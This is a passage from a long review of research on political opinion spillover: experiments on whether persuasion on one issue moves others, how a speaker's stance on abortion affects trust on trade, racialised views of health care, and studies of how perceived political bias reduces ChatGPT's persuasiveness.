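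Respondents then answered four more questions, about whether officials with religious objections could refuse marriage licences to same-sex couples, a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, and two kinds of school prayer. The religious wording made almost no difference to the answers. Only one of the eight estimates across the two samples was significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one expected. People who had seen the religious wording were about four percentage points less likely to say that officials could refuse licences.

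This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the op-eds. The estimates are less precise, and for the same-sex marriage ban even the larger replication can't rule out a spillover about half the size of the direct effect. A more basic problem is that the two groups answered different questions, one about all employers and the other about religious employers only. People could answer these differently without changing their minds, so there may have been no change of opinion to spread to other issues.

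The last experiment repeated one by Trump and White (2018), which changed the vertical scale of a graph so that the rise in American income inequality looked either steep or almost flat. The share of people who believed that inequality had increased was 26 percentage points higher among those who saw the steep graph in the original, and 23 points higher in the replication. If changing one belief about the economy changes related beliefs, those who saw the steep graph should also have found the economic system less fair. Their scores on a scale of how justified people think the system is were 0.18 standard deviations lower in the original and 0.07 lower in the replication, but neither difference was significant.

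Coppock and Green count this as further evidence against dynamic constraint, but the null result is less convincing than the one from the op-eds. Both estimates are in the direction spillover predicts. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined estimate of −0.10, with a 95% interval from about −0.21 to 0.01. The interval only just includes zero, and it also includes effects large enough to matter.

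The graph experiment helps answer an objection to the other two. The people an op-ed persuades may be easy to persuade because their opinions are the most loosely connected. People with tightly connected opinions would keep their view on the target issue, so researchers would never learn whether changing it would change their other opinions. The graph changed so many people's beliefs that they probably included some of these people. Coppock and Green accept that this is only a partial answer. They suggest trying repeatedly to change the same people's minds until everyone has changed at least once.

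Other researchers have had similar results. Coppock and Green cite Hopkins and Mummolo (2017), who showed people short arguments by senators against wasteful spending in one area. For the most part, the arguments changed opinions about spending in that area and no other. Peyton (2020) changed people's trust in government but found no effect on their support for redistribution.

### Experiments in which other opinions moved

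Some experiments have found spillover. Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied canvassers who talked door to door with voters about transgender rights. According to Coppock and Green, who call it an interesting exception, the conversations also changed opinions on gay rights. Part of the reason may be that a conversation differs from an op-ed. If a canvasser gets a voter to think about prejudice, the voter can apply the thought to gay people without first changing her mind about transgender rights. The experiment shows that talking about one group can affect opinions about another, but it doesn't show whether opinions about the first group have to change first.

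The most systematic positive evidence comes from two experiments on Americans, with 3,004 and 2,999 participants, reported by Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. During the first wave, they measured a range of attitudes and mapped which ones lay close together in the sample as a whole. They then registered predictions about which attitudes would change and by how much. In the second wave, randomly chosen participants received material designed to change their attitude to banking, to terrorism (in the first experiment) or to crime (in the second), and a control group received none.

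The target attitudes and some others changed. Attitudes closer to the target on the map typically changed more than distant ones. Brandt told the Niskanen Center that these secondary changes "are not big" because they are side effects of fairly weak persuasion. He added that in simulations, changing one attitude often fails to move the rest because connected attitudes hold each other in place.

This result can be reconciled with the op-ed findings. Most people's attitudes toward Amtrak and the flat tax are probably only distantly related, so Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt would expect little movement between them. They also looked for a pattern across many attitudes, which can reveal small effects that an average over all of them would hide. Their result is harder to reconcile with the religious-employers experiment, which found no detectable spillover between closely related issues.

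But a message about terrorism may also directly affect opinions on related subjects such as surveillance or border control, usually more on close subjects than on distant ones. The pattern that Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found would then appear even if no attitude influenced any other. They report that changes in the target attitude statistically accounted for changes in the others, but such mediation analysis rests on assumptions that randomising the message doesn't guarantee. For instance, a person who reads the message carefully may change more on every subject it touches.

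Psychologists have studied similar effects under the names "secondary transfer effects" and "lateral attitude change". Work on lateral attitude change also allows for a message to change a related attitude without changing the one it targets, which political scientists rarely look for. This could easily happen to our rater. Her views on Ukraine are firm, so an argument against arming Ukraine might leave them intact and still weaken her milder support for aid to Israel. In Coppock and Green's framework, a change on the related issue without a change on the targeted one is evidence against dynamic constraint, and they would suspect that the researcher had mixed up which issue was the target. Their op-eds produced no sign of this pattern, but they were a poor test for it because they did change opinion on their targets.

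### Does it help to point out the connection?

Opinions might fail to spread simply because people don't think of the other issue. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, turned this idea into a small model. Suppose a person's beliefs about two related issues each lie between 0 and 1, and call the distance between them d. Inconsistency bothers her, at a cost of λd², where λ is how much she minds it. She can remove the inconsistency by thinking the matter through and bringing the second belief into line with the first. That costs her ck, where k is the effort of doing so unaided and c is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller when something reminds her of the connection. She makes the effort only if

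λd² > ck.

Suppose λ = 1, k = 0.1, and both beliefs start at 0.5. A message moves the first belief to 0.7, so d is 0.2 and the inconsistency penalty is 0.04. Without a reminder (c = 1), the effort of changing the second belief is 0.1, which is more than the penalty, so she leaves it alone. A reminder that lowers c to 0.3 reduces the effort to 0.03, and she changes it. If the message had moved her first belief to 0.9, the penalty would have been 0.16 and she would have changed the second belief without a reminder. So the model also predicts that big changes of opinion spread more readily than small ones.

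Keskintürk tested the idea on 2,414 Americans. Some received information about income inequality and others about social mobility, meaning people's chances of moving up or down the economic ladder. Half of these groups also read a sentence connecting the two topics, for example that, according to some experts, "income inequality may be linked to differences in social mobility". The study also included a control group.

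The information changed beliefs about its own subject, as expected. Beliefs about the other subject did not change detectably, with or without the connecting sentence. In the groups that read the sentence, the estimates are in the predicted direction but very imprecise, so a modest effect remains possible. The sentence is also rather mild. It says only that some experts think the two subjects may be linked, not how readers who change their minds about inequality should revise their beliefs about mobility.

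Keskintürk originally decided not to publish the result, and says that nearly everyone who looks for dynamic constraint leaves their results unpublished. If so, the published experiments probably make spillover look more common than it is.

Coppock and Green had more success with a more direct approach. They asked people whether they generally preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, and then whether they wanted to spend more or less on education. In the first sample, 30% contradicted themselves, as did 24% in the replication. (According to the *Errata*, both samples came from Lucid, although the article attributes one to MTurk.) A random half of those who contradicted themselves then read a message pointing out the mismatch and answered the education question again.

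All participants then gave their views on five other areas of spending, including Medicare, defence and foreign aid. Coppock and Green averaged these views on a scale from −1 (cut everything) to 1 (increase everything). Among people who said they wanted a smaller government, the average was 0.32 without the message and about 0.14 with it. In the replication, the averages were 0.23 and 0.08. Too few people had contradicted themselves in the other direction to draw firm conclusions about them.

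So people can make their opinions more consistent when someone points out that they conflict. In Keskintürk's model, a reminder reduces the effort of being consistent, while a rebuke increases the penalty for being inconsistent. Coppock and Green suspect that politicians hold such predictable sets of opinions because others point it out whenever they stray. Some participants may just have wanted to avoid a second rebuke, though, since the new questions came immediately after the first. A chatbot that pointed out a user's inconsistent views of two wars might have the same effect, even if it didn't persuade the user of anything about either war.

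### European opinion after the invasion of Ukraine

The European Social Survey was interviewing people in Greece, Italy, Montenegro, the Netherlands, North Macedonia, Norway, Portugal and Switzerland when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The organisers had fixed the interview dates in advance, so whether a person answered just before or just after the invasion was more or less a matter of chance. Klymak and Vlandas (2024), in *Do wars abroad affect attitudes at home?*, compared the two groups on 12 attitudes, using periods from 7 to 60 days after the invasion.

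People interviewed after the invasion attached more importance to living in a democracy and were less willing to accept a strong leader who stands above the law. They were also more supportive of the government reducing income differences, and this effect lasted over the longer periods. Support for leaving the European Union fell and support for further unification rose, but both effects faded. Views of immigration's effect on the economy and culture improved in the first month, while willingness to admit more immigrants increased only later. *Conflict Abroad and Political Trust at Home*, a study of eleven European countries that uses the same survey, finds that the invasion also increased trust in politicians.

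The comparison is not quite as clean as an experiment. The earlier working paper, *The Impact of Russia's Invasion on European Attitudes* (Klymak and Vlandas, 2023), reports that the people interviewed before and after the invasion differed in some characteristics, and it reweights the sample to correct for this. Greece and Italy also have much larger samples than the other countries. The charts use 90% intervals, so with 12 attitudes we would expect about one to look significant in any given period by chance. But several related attitudes moved in the same direction, which is hard to explain by chance.

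These results are not a clean test of dynamic constraint, because the invasion may have changed opinions about the welfare state directly. People presumably changed their minds about Russia and then about the welfare state, but the first change need not have caused the second. Klymak and Vlandas call the invasion a "multidimensional shock". It threatened Europe's security, pushed up prices, sent millions of refugees across borders and brought Ukraine closer to the European Union. A Greek pensioner worried about her heating bill had a good reason to want more redistribution, whatever she thought of Russia.

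### Chinese opinion on Taiwan

An experiment in China comes closer to testing whether one conflict affects opinion on another. Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024), in *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, randomly assigned people to read an excerpt from a report by the state news agency Xinhua, either about Russia's invasion of Ukraine or, for the control group, about a Chinese festival. The researchers surveyed 4,008 people in June 2022 and another 3,193 a year later.

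Reading about the invasion raised support for using force against Taiwan by 0.21 points on a five-point scale in 2022 and by 0.18 points in 2023. The share in favour rose by about eight percentage points in both years, from a little under half in 2022 and from about 57% in 2023. Support for using military force in general rose by 0.17 points in 2022 and by 0.08 points in 2023, but the 2023 increase was not statistically significant.

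The effect on Taiwan is about 0.19 standard deviations, far more than the 0.004 by which the op-eds moved opinion on non-target issues in Coppock and Green's largest sample. But Aksoy and colleagues reminded people of the war in Ukraine; they did not try to change opinions of it and then test whether the change spread. People can easily draw lessons from one war about another possible war. After reading about the invasion, they were less likely to think that disputes can end peacefully and more optimistic that military force would succeed. Statistically, these beliefs accounted for part of the increase in support for force, though the analysis needs the same kind of assumptions as Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's.

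Among participants whose excerpt also described Western military measures, the increase in support for force was no longer distinguishable from zero. We would expect this if people were learning about the prospects of using force. The control excerpt, a cheerful story about a festival, may also have contributed to the effect by putting people in a peaceful mood. Aksoy and colleagues think the mood is unlikely to explain most of the effect but can't rule out some bias.

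### Ukrainian, Afghan and Somali refugees

Moise, Dennison and Kriesi (2023), in *European attitudes to refugees after the Russian invasion of Ukraine*, interviewed 6,338 people in France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland in March or April 2022 and again in July. Each time, they rated on an 11-point scale how much they agreed with letting refugees from Ukraine, Afghanistan and Somalia stay.

About a fifth of respondents changed sides on Ukrainian refugees within those four months. Those who became more favourable to Ukrainians also tended to become more favourable to Afghans and Somalis, even after Moise and colleagues accounted for changes in respondents' views on immigration and the war. The researchers call this a spill-over effect and suggest that sympathy for Ukrainians may have extended to other people fleeing conflict, or that people felt uneasy about welcoming one group and rejecting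 another.

The researchers interviewed the same people twice and randomised the order of the questions, so neither fixed differences between people nor question order can explain the result. But something else may have changed between the two interviews. By July, inflation and energy prices had taken over much of the news, and people newly worried about money might have become less sympathetic to every group of refugees at once. A respondent's mood on the day could also raise or lower all three answers. About 60% of those who changed sides on Ukrainians turned against them, so the pattern may owe as much to declining generosity as to sympathy spreading from one group to another.

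Another of their results points against spillover. When a person's trust in Russia fell between the two interviews, support for Ukrainian refugees tended to rise, while support for Afghan and Somali refugees did not. Distrust of Russia is relevant to Ukraine but hardly to Somalia, so it resembles the information in a Coppock and Green experiment, except that nobody assigned it at random. If a change of opinion about Ukrainian refugees spread to Somali refugees, we would expect support for Somalis to rise at least slightly too. Growing trust in Ukraine, the United States and NATO did go with more support for all three groups, but that is a less specific cause, since someone who comes to trust Western governments more may also come to trust them to manage refugees.

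### Why a war can move many opinions at once

Coppock and Green call events like these compound treatments. In a medical trial, a compound treatment would be several drugs in one pill: if the patient's fever and rash both clear up, this doesn't show that curing the fever cured the rash. A war likewise consists of many things that happen at the same time, and each of them can affect a different opinion. For any event, we can write

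total change in opinion B = direct effect of the event on B + s × change in opinion A,

where s is the share of a change in opinion A that carries over to opinion B. The op-ed experiments estimate s by using information that should have no direct effect on B. Event studies measure the total on the left. A large total is perfectly compatible with an s of zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an invasion raises support for sanctions on Russia by 0.40 standard deviations and support for redistribution by 0.10. Even if s were 6%, the top of the interval from the op-eds, the change on sanctions would add only 0.40 × 0.06 = 0.024 to support for redistribution. The other 0.076 would have to come directly from the invasion, for instance through its effect on prices.

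Looking only at the first days after an event helps a little, because fewer other things have had time to happen. Klymak and Vlandas make this point and note that the invasion becomes more of a "bundled treatment" as the period gets longer. They found that willingness to admit more immigrants rose only after about a month, by which time refugees had arrived and Europeans had much more to react to than news of the invasion. But even on the first day, people learned that Russia was dangerous, that an authoritarian government had started a war, and that Europe might have to respond together.

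Klymak and Vlandas also looked at the wars in Iraq and Syria and found no statistically significant effect on the same attitudes. This fits the idea that the 2022 invasion affected attitudes in Europe mainly through its particular consequences, rather than through the mere fact of a war abroad. The comparison is only weak evidence, since these wars differ in many other ways.

The event studies don't show that s is zero either. The experiments that estimate it mostly concern American domestic issues, and none tested whether changing people's minds about one war changes their opinions about another. The value could well be higher for Ukraine and Israel, which many people already think of together, than for Amtrak and the flat tax. It may also depend on the size of the change. If Keskintürk's model is right, an op-ed that slightly shifts one opinion may leave the others unchanged, while a war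 that reverses it could force people to rethink them.

When two wars are going on at once, even news about only one of them can act as a compound treatment. If the United States diverted air-defence missiles from Ukraine to Israel, our rater might become less keen on arming Israel because she thinks Ukraine needs the missiles more, and she might also become more worried about Ukraine. Both opinions would have changed in the same week, each for a separate reason.

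## How a speaker's stance on one issue changes responses to the speaker on another

The experiments on persuasion changed what people read about one issue and looked for changes in their other opinions. Unlike most of those participants, our rater knows what the same speaker has already told her about another issue, and this can make a large difference. Americans are much less willing to follow a speaker's advice on trade if they dislike what the speaker says about abortion, but agreeing with the speaker about abortion makes them barely more willing.

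### A trade deal and a stance on abortion

Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, tested this on about 6,500 American adults. (The latest version of the paper is from April 2026.) The main experiment, with roughly 3,000 of them, concerned the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that the United States has not joined. Respondents first said whether they supported or opposed strict legal restrictions on abortion. Bonomi then randomly assigned them to one of seven groups:

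- One group read nothing.
- Two groups read a short passage from a political speech about the trade deal. One passage said that joining would create jobs and lower prices, and the other said it would destroy jobs.
- Four groups read one of these passages together with a stance on abortion from the same speech, either for or against abortion rights.

Everyone then said whether they supported joining. The table gives the differences in support, in percentage points.

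| What people read | Compared with reading the same trade argument alone | Compared with reading nothing |
|---|---|---|
| For joining, speaker agrees with them on abortion | +2.4 | +4.4 |
| For joining, speaker disagrees with them on abortion | −12.8 | −10.9 |
| Against joining, speaker agrees with them on abortion | −0.6 | −48.3 |
| Against joining, speaker disagrees with them on abortion | +20.3 | −27.5 |

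On its own, the argument against joining reduced support by about 48 points. When it came from someone who disagreed with the reader on abortion, it reduced support by only 27.5 points, about two fifths less. People who read the argument for joining from a speaker they disagreed with on abortion were 11 points less likely to support joining than people who had read nothing.

The effects of agreement, 2.4 and 0.6 points in the speaker's favour, are too small to distinguish from zero. Bonomi's standard errors and sample sizes imply that roughly 85% of those who read no argument already supported the deal, so the argument for joining had little room to increase support. But well over a third of those who read the argument against joining still favoured it, so a like-minded speaker could have persuaded many more of them but did not.

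The wording may also have made the benefit of agreement look smaller than it is. The speech in favour of abortion rights said abortion should "always be allowed, with no restrictions". Bonomi counted respondents as pro-choice if they opposed strict restrictions, but many of them would accept mild ones and may have found the speaker on their side rather extreme. A milder statement might have earned more goodwill, and a milder one from the other side might have done less damage.

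### Why it matters that one person said both things

Reading about abortion might change how people answer any political question, regardless of what they think of the speaker, for instance by reminding them of the divide between conservatives and progressives. Bonomi tested this by giving one group the anti-abortion passage without the trade argument. This group supported the trade deal about as much as the group that read nothing, though the estimate for people who oppose abortion is imprecise.

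A follow-up experiment tested the role of the speaker more directly. Some participants read only the argument for the deal, some also read the anti-abortion passage from the same speaker, and some read both passages attributed to different sources. When both passages came from one speaker, participants who favoured abortion rights were over 11 points less likely to support the deal than those who read the trade argument alone. This drop disappeared when the passages came from different sources.

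This is the clearest evidence that source spillover differs from a change that spreads through a person's own opinions. Both groups read the same words about abortion and trade, so any effect of the words themselves should have appeared in both. The first statement mattered only when readers could hold it against the person making the second.

A stance on abortion also strongly suggests the speaker's party, and people often reject whatever the other party proposes. The follow-up introduced the speaker as belonging to no party, and the loss was still about as large as in the main experiment. Among independents in the main experiment, the argument for joining lost 18 points, compared with 13 in the full sample. Party seems to account for part of the effect on the argument against joining. When Bonomi took into account whether the abortion stance was typical of the reader's own party or the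 opposing one, the loss from disagreement fell from 20 to 15 points, and a stance typical of the opposing party brought a further loss of 11 points.

### Taxes, adoption and the reverse direction

Bonomi repeated the test with another pair of issues and 2,000 new participants. The economic proposal was to cut income taxes and raise a value-added tax, and the social one was to ban transgender people from adopting children. People who favoured allowing the adoptions were 8 points less likely to support the tax proposal when the speaker also endorsed the ban. Again, there was no sign that agreeing with the speaker on the social issue made people more likely to support the economic proposal.

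The effect doesn't seem to run from economic issues to moral ones. Adding an argument for the trade deal did not detectably change how people responded to the speaker's stance on abortion, and adding the tax proposal did not change how they responded to the adoption ban. Bonomi's explanation is that moral disagreement exposes deeper divisions between groups. But people may also have firmer opinions about abortion than about trade, and someone who knows little about a trade deal has good reason to consider who is recommending it. On an 11-point scale, respondents rated their knowledge of abortion policy at 7.7 and of trade policy at about 4.5.

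Source spillover can also create static constraint, a correlation between people's attitudes on different issues. In a preliminary survey of 600 Americans, support for abortion rights correlated positively with support for a trade deal among people who had read only the speaker's argument for the deal. Among those who had also read the same speaker's case against abortion, the correlation was negative. This happened because one side of the abortion debate disliked the person recommending the deal, and it didn't require anyone to change their mind about abortion or see a logical connection between abortion and trade.

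This may help explain why Americans' opinions on different issues have become more closely connected. In Pew surveys that Bonomi cites, the correlation between views on gay marriage and on government regulation rose from 0.11 in 2004 to 0.34 in 2019. Political advertisements also became much more likely to cover social and economic issues together. These trends have many other possible causes, and Bonomi offers them as motivation rather than proof.

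### Why simple trust predicts that agreement should help

The obvious explanation is that people trust a speaker less after a disagreement. Bonomi considers two versions of this. In the first, the reader thinks that people who disagree with her about abortion are poorly informed, so their advice on trade is worth less. In the second, the reader thinks they are well informed but want different things from the economy than she does.

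Only the second version can explain why the argument for joining backfired. If a reader thinks the speaker's interests usually conflict with hers, she will expect a policy that is good for the speaker to be probably bad for her, so she should like the trade deal less after hearing the speaker praise it. Praise from someone she merely considers ignorant might be worthless, but it would give her no reason to turn against the deal.

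But both versions have trouble with the missing gain from agreement. Suppose a reader has heard a speaker recommend the trade deal, and let p be the probability she then gives to the deal being good for her. If she doesn't know the speaker's view on abortion, she has to allow for both possibilities. The law of total probability says that

p(unknown) = λ × p(agrees) + (1 − λ) × p(disagrees),

where λ is the probability she gives to the speaker agreeing with her about abortion. This makes p(unknown) a weighted average of the other two. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if learning of a disagreement lowers p, learning of an agreement has to raise it. Rearranging the equation gives the size of the gain:

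gain from agreement = (1 − λ) ÷ λ × loss from disagreement.

Bonomi reports that about 40% of people guessed that the speaker disagreed with them on abortion. If we take λ to be 0.6, the gain from agreement should be two thirds of the loss from disagreement. The argument against joining lost 20.3 points from disagreement, so it should have gained about 13.5 from agreement. It gained 0.6, with a 95% interval whose upper limit is about 7. The argument in favour of joining should have gained 8.5 points but gained 2.4, also with an upper limit of about 7. This second comparison is a less fair test, since the predicted gain would take support to around 96%.

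The calculation is rough because the equation describes beliefs, while the experiment measured the share of people who supported the deal. The result also depends on λ. If people tend to assume that a stranger shares their values until they hear otherwise, λ is high and confirming the assumption adds little. A λ of about 0.75 would lower the predicted gain for the argument against joining to 7 points, just inside the interval. So the results count against simple trust but don't quite rule it out. It would help to ask readers how likely they think the speaker is to agree with them, and then see whether those who expected disagreement respond more to agreement.

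### Moving away from the other side

Bonomi prefers an explanation based on group identity. When a speaker attacks a reader's moral views, the reader becomes more conscious of belonging to one side of a cultural divide. If the same speaker recommends a trade deal, the reader begins to see the deal as something the other side wants and supports it less. A speaker who agrees with the reader's moral views has no such effect, because agreement doesn't threaten the reader.

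The model expresses this in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which is zero when p is 50% and positive when p is higher. For a reader who has heard both statements,

log-odds(recommendation is right) = log-odds after the trade argument alone + η × d.

Here η is how strongly the abortion stance activates her identity, and d is how much more she associates the recommended position with her own side than with the other. If she associates the position more with the other side, d is negative.

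Suppose the trade argument alone leaves a reader 70% confident that joining is right, which is a log-odds of 0.85. After hearing an opponent of abortion rights recommend the deal, she thinks that 40% of people on her own side and 60% of people on the other side would support it. The model then gives

d = ln[(0.4 ÷ 0.6) ÷ (0.6 ÷ 0.4)] = −0.81.

If η is 1, her log-odds fall to 0.04, which corresponds to 51% confidence. If the speaker had agreed with her about abortion, η would be 0 and she would still be 70% confident.

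When Bonomi analysed the experiment's answers on their original four-point scale, disagreement about abortion shifted them by about 0.83 log-odds for both trade arguments. The losses of 13 and 20 points are therefore closer than they look. The loss in percentage points was smaller for the argument in favour of joining mainly because a large majority of its readers supported the deal.

However, the experiments measured whether people supported the deal, not η or d, so they can show at most the product of the two. If the reader in the example had an η of 2 and thought that 45% of her side and 55% of the other side supported the deal, her log-odds would fall by almost the same amount. To separate η from d, a researcher would have to ask people, after they read the speech, how strongly they identify with their side and which side they think supports the deal.

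Bonomi also builds into the model some of what it is meant to explain. Agreement has no effect because Bonomi sets η to zero for a speaker who agrees, and separating the speakers weakens the effect because Bonomi assumes that d is then closer to zero. Both assumptions are plausible, and social psychology research supports the idea that a moral threat matters more than moral support. But the results would also fit a simpler explanation, that people come to dislike the speaker and answer accordingly. Respondents answered the trade question right after reading the speech, and some may have said "oppose" mostly to express their dislike of the speaker.

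### Political agreement and a task about shapes

People also seem to let political disagreement affect their judgement of a speaker's competence, even at a task unrelated to politics. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, had Americans sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". The right answers were random, but participants didn't know this. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with various political statements.

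After each answer, participants saw the answer of one of four "sources", which were computer programs presented as other people. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one was right on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%, which is chance level. Participants saw each source answer 20 political questions and 20 shape questions, and after every shape they learned whether the source had been right.

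They then rated how competent each source was at the shape task, from 0 to 100. In a final round, they classified new shapes and could see the answer of one of two sources before deciding. They believed that part of their pay depended on doing well. The table shows the results of the first experiment, then those of a second, nearly identical one.

| Source | Competence rating | How often participants chose it | How often they changed their answer when it disagreed |
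|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 75 / 72 | 33% / 33% | 62% / 58% |
| Like-minded, random | 69 / 67 | 30% / 27% | 57% / 45% |
| Unlike-minded, accurate | 63 / 62 | 24% / 23% | 58% / 52% |
| Unlike-minded, random | 56 / 58 | 13% / 18% | 42% / 41% |

Participants gave a higher rating to the politically like-minded source that was guessing than to the unlike-minded one that was usually right (69 against 63). In the first experiment, political agreement raised a source's rating by 12 or 13 points, while being right much more often raised it by only 6 or 7. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, with slightly smaller differences.

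The effects on behaviour were weaker. In the first experiment, participants consulted the like-minded guesser more often than the accurate source they disagreed with, but in the second the difference was not statistically significant. Once they had seen an answer, the accurate source they disagreed with changed their minds at least as often as the like-minded guesser did. Participants seem to have been more biased in rating the sources than in using their answers, which is a problem for a study that relies on ratings.

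The samples are small and selected. Before the competence ratings, participants were asked twelve times which of two sources was more similar to them, and only those who got at least eleven right went on to the final round. In the first experiment 97 of 154 people passed, and in the second 101 of 186 did. The results describe people who had clearly noticed which sources shared their politics. In the second experiment, those who passed also did better on the attention checks. A distracted rater might not remember a chatbot's earlier stance well enough to rate its next answer lower because of it.

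The test may also have strengthened the effect, because participants who have just answered twelve questions about who is similar to them will have similarity in mind when they rate competence. The second experiment used the same test, so it can't rule this out, and no independent team seems to have repeated the study.

The study also does not show whether agreement and disagreement have unequal effects, because every source either mostly agreed or mostly disagreed with the participant. A source whose political views were unknown would have provided a neutral comparison, as the trade argument alone did in Bonomi's experiment. Without one, the 12-point gap could reflect a reward for agreement, a penalty for disagreement, or both. Marks and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which liking a person in one respect makes people think well of them in others. A halo effect would normally work in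 both directions, with agreement helping a speaker and disagreement hurting them, which fits poorly with Bonomi's result.

### Obama and health care

A well-known speaker can also affect how people judge a policy without saying anything about another issue. Tesler (2012), in *The Spillover of Racialization into Health Care*, argued that Barack Obama's close association with health care reform led Americans to judge it partly by their racial attitudes. This resembles source spillover in that feelings about a speaker may carry over to what the speaker proposes, but it differs because Obama's race is not a stance he took.

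Tesler measured racial attitudes mainly with a scale of "racial resentment", based on questions such as whether black Americans get more than they deserve. One survey covered the same people in March and September 2009, before and after Obama's plan came to dominate the news. Among white respondents with the same party, ideology and views on the size of government, the most resentful supported government health insurance less than the least resentful did. The gap was about 10% of the support scale's range in March and 18% in September.

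Many other things happened in those six months, so Tesler also ran an experiment in November 2009. He attributed the same two policies, universal coverage and a public insurance plan, to Obama, to Bill Clinton in 1993, or to "some people." The gap in support between the least and most resentful white respondents was 23% of the scale with Clinton's name and 40% with Obama's. Both presidents were Democrats, so party alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

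Racial resentment mattered somewhat more when the question named Obama than when it referred to "some people", but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Tesler's explanation is that respondents already had Obama in mind because his plan was widely covered in the news. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence rests mostly on the comparison with Clinton, and the two presidents differ in more than race. Clinton's plan was 16 years old and had failed, while Obama's was before Congress at the time.

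Critics have also questioned what the scale measures. Someone who wants the government to do less for everybody may give answers that look like racial resentment, so the scale may partly measure ordinary conservatism. Tesler knew of this objection and also asked people to rate how hardworking and intelligent different racial groups are. Negative stereotypes of black Americans also reduced support for the policies more when they were attributed to Obama than when they were attributed to Clinton. However, this measure is also flawed because people may hide such stereotypes from a pollster.

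Pacific Standard's *What Academic Research Really Says About Race and the Obama Presidency* objects to how commentators have used the findings. It cites the writer Seth Ackerman, who pointed out that party and ideology each had about one and a half times the effect of racial resentment. Ackerman also noted that white support for the 2009 economic stimulus was higher overall when the question named Obama as its author. Both points are fair, and neither contradicts Tesler, who claimed that racial attitudes mattered more than before, not that they mattered most. The article is less fair when it quotes Tesler's admission that he couldn't separate the effect of Obama's race from that of his party. He was writing about the surveys over time, and he ran the experiment to address that problem.

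In the stimulus result, naming Obama instead of Democrats in Congress lowered support among the most resentful white respondents but raised it among the least resentful. Black Americans' support was also higher for Obama's health plan than for Clinton's, at 83% compared with 69% in pooled polls, while white support was lower, at 38% compared with 43%. Goodwill towards a speaker can therefore increase support for a proposal. Obama's supporters had far stronger feelings about him than anyone could have about Bonomi's anonymous politician, which may be why agreement helped in one case and not in the other. Someone who has used the same chatbot for years could likewise have stronger feelings about it than a study participant using it for the first time.

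Such associations can also last. *The Persistence of Racialized Health Care Attitudes* (2019) used surveys from 2008 to 2017 and found a consistent link between racial resentment and white adults' opinions of the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health care law. Tesler himself expected health care to be an unusually favourable case for spillover, because no other policy was likely to become so closely tied to Obama and opinions on health care had been rather unstable before 2009.

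### When both issues are moral

None of these studies pairs two wars. Bonomi paired a moal issue with an economic one, Marks and colleagues paired politics with meaningless shapes, and Tesler studied feelings about a president's race. In each case, many people had weak or unstable opinions on the second subject, or none. But people with strong feelings about Ukraine often have strong feelings about Gaza too, and many see both wars in moral terms.

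Bonomi's finding that economic stances don't affect responses on moral issues has two possible explanations, so it's hard to say whether it makes spillover between the wars more or less likely. If it takes a moral disagreement to turn people against a speaker, a speaker's stance on either war should affect how people respond to the speaker on the other. If opinions on abortion were too firm to move, opinions on Gaza may be too, and a chatbot's answer on Ukraine would make little difference to what people think about Israel.

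Ratings of the answer on Israel could still change. Bonomi measured support for the trade deal, not approval of the speech, so the experiments don't show how much less people think of a speaker when their own opinions don't change.

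## What experiments show about how people judge AI systems with political stances

People who dislike what a politician says about abortion become less willing to follow the same politician on trade. Perceived political bias seems to count against AI systems too. ChatGPT was less persuasive to Americans who had read that it was biased against their party, and people who read about one AI system behaving badly thought worse of AI systems in general. Each of these experiments tests part of what might happen to our rater, but none varied what a chatbot said about one war and then measured how people rated its answer about another.

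### A warning that ChatGPT is on the other side

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue the participant out of that belief over three rounds, without making up evidence.

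Before the conversation, chance decided which of four things participants saw:

- no information;
- a general notice that AI systems may have biases despite their developers' efforts;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's side;
- a stronger warning, which added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

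Democrats who got a warning read that ChatGPT leaned right, and Republicans read that it leaned left.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings cut persuasion by 23% (95% interval 9% to 35%) and 28% (16% to 40%). Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning.

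The general notice about bias made no detectable difference. People apparently minded hearing that ChatGPT might be biased only if the bias was against their own side. This resembles Bonomi's finding that disagreement with a human speaker does damage. But the experiment can't show whether agreement would have helped, because nobody read that ChatGPT leaned towards their own party.

This is close to source spillover, except that the suspicion came from a warning rather than from the chatbot's stance on another issue. The warning said that the bias could affect answers on "political, economic, and social issues", so anyone who distrusted ChatGPT on tax cuts was applying the warning to a subject it covered. Our rater has read only one answer about Ukraine, and has to decide for herself whether it has any bearing on the chatbot's answer on Israel.

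It's hard to say whether a warning from researchers or a single answer from the AI system would have the larger effect. The warning carries some authority and describes a general pattern, whereas the answer might be a one-off. But people may trust their own reading of the answer more than someone else's warning, especially on a war they care about.

The experiment also measured people's beliefs about economics, not their approval of what ChatGPT wrote. The closest it came to measuring approval was asking how persuasive the chatbot's arguments had been. The stronger warning lowered the average answer by 0.31 standard deviations, but this drop is ambiguous because people who had changed their minds less would naturally call the arguments less persuasive.

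DiGiuseppe and Robison searched the transcripts for reasons. They had an AI model compare pairs of conversations and judge which participant was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote and argued more, but there was little sign that they dismissed the chatbot or lost interest.

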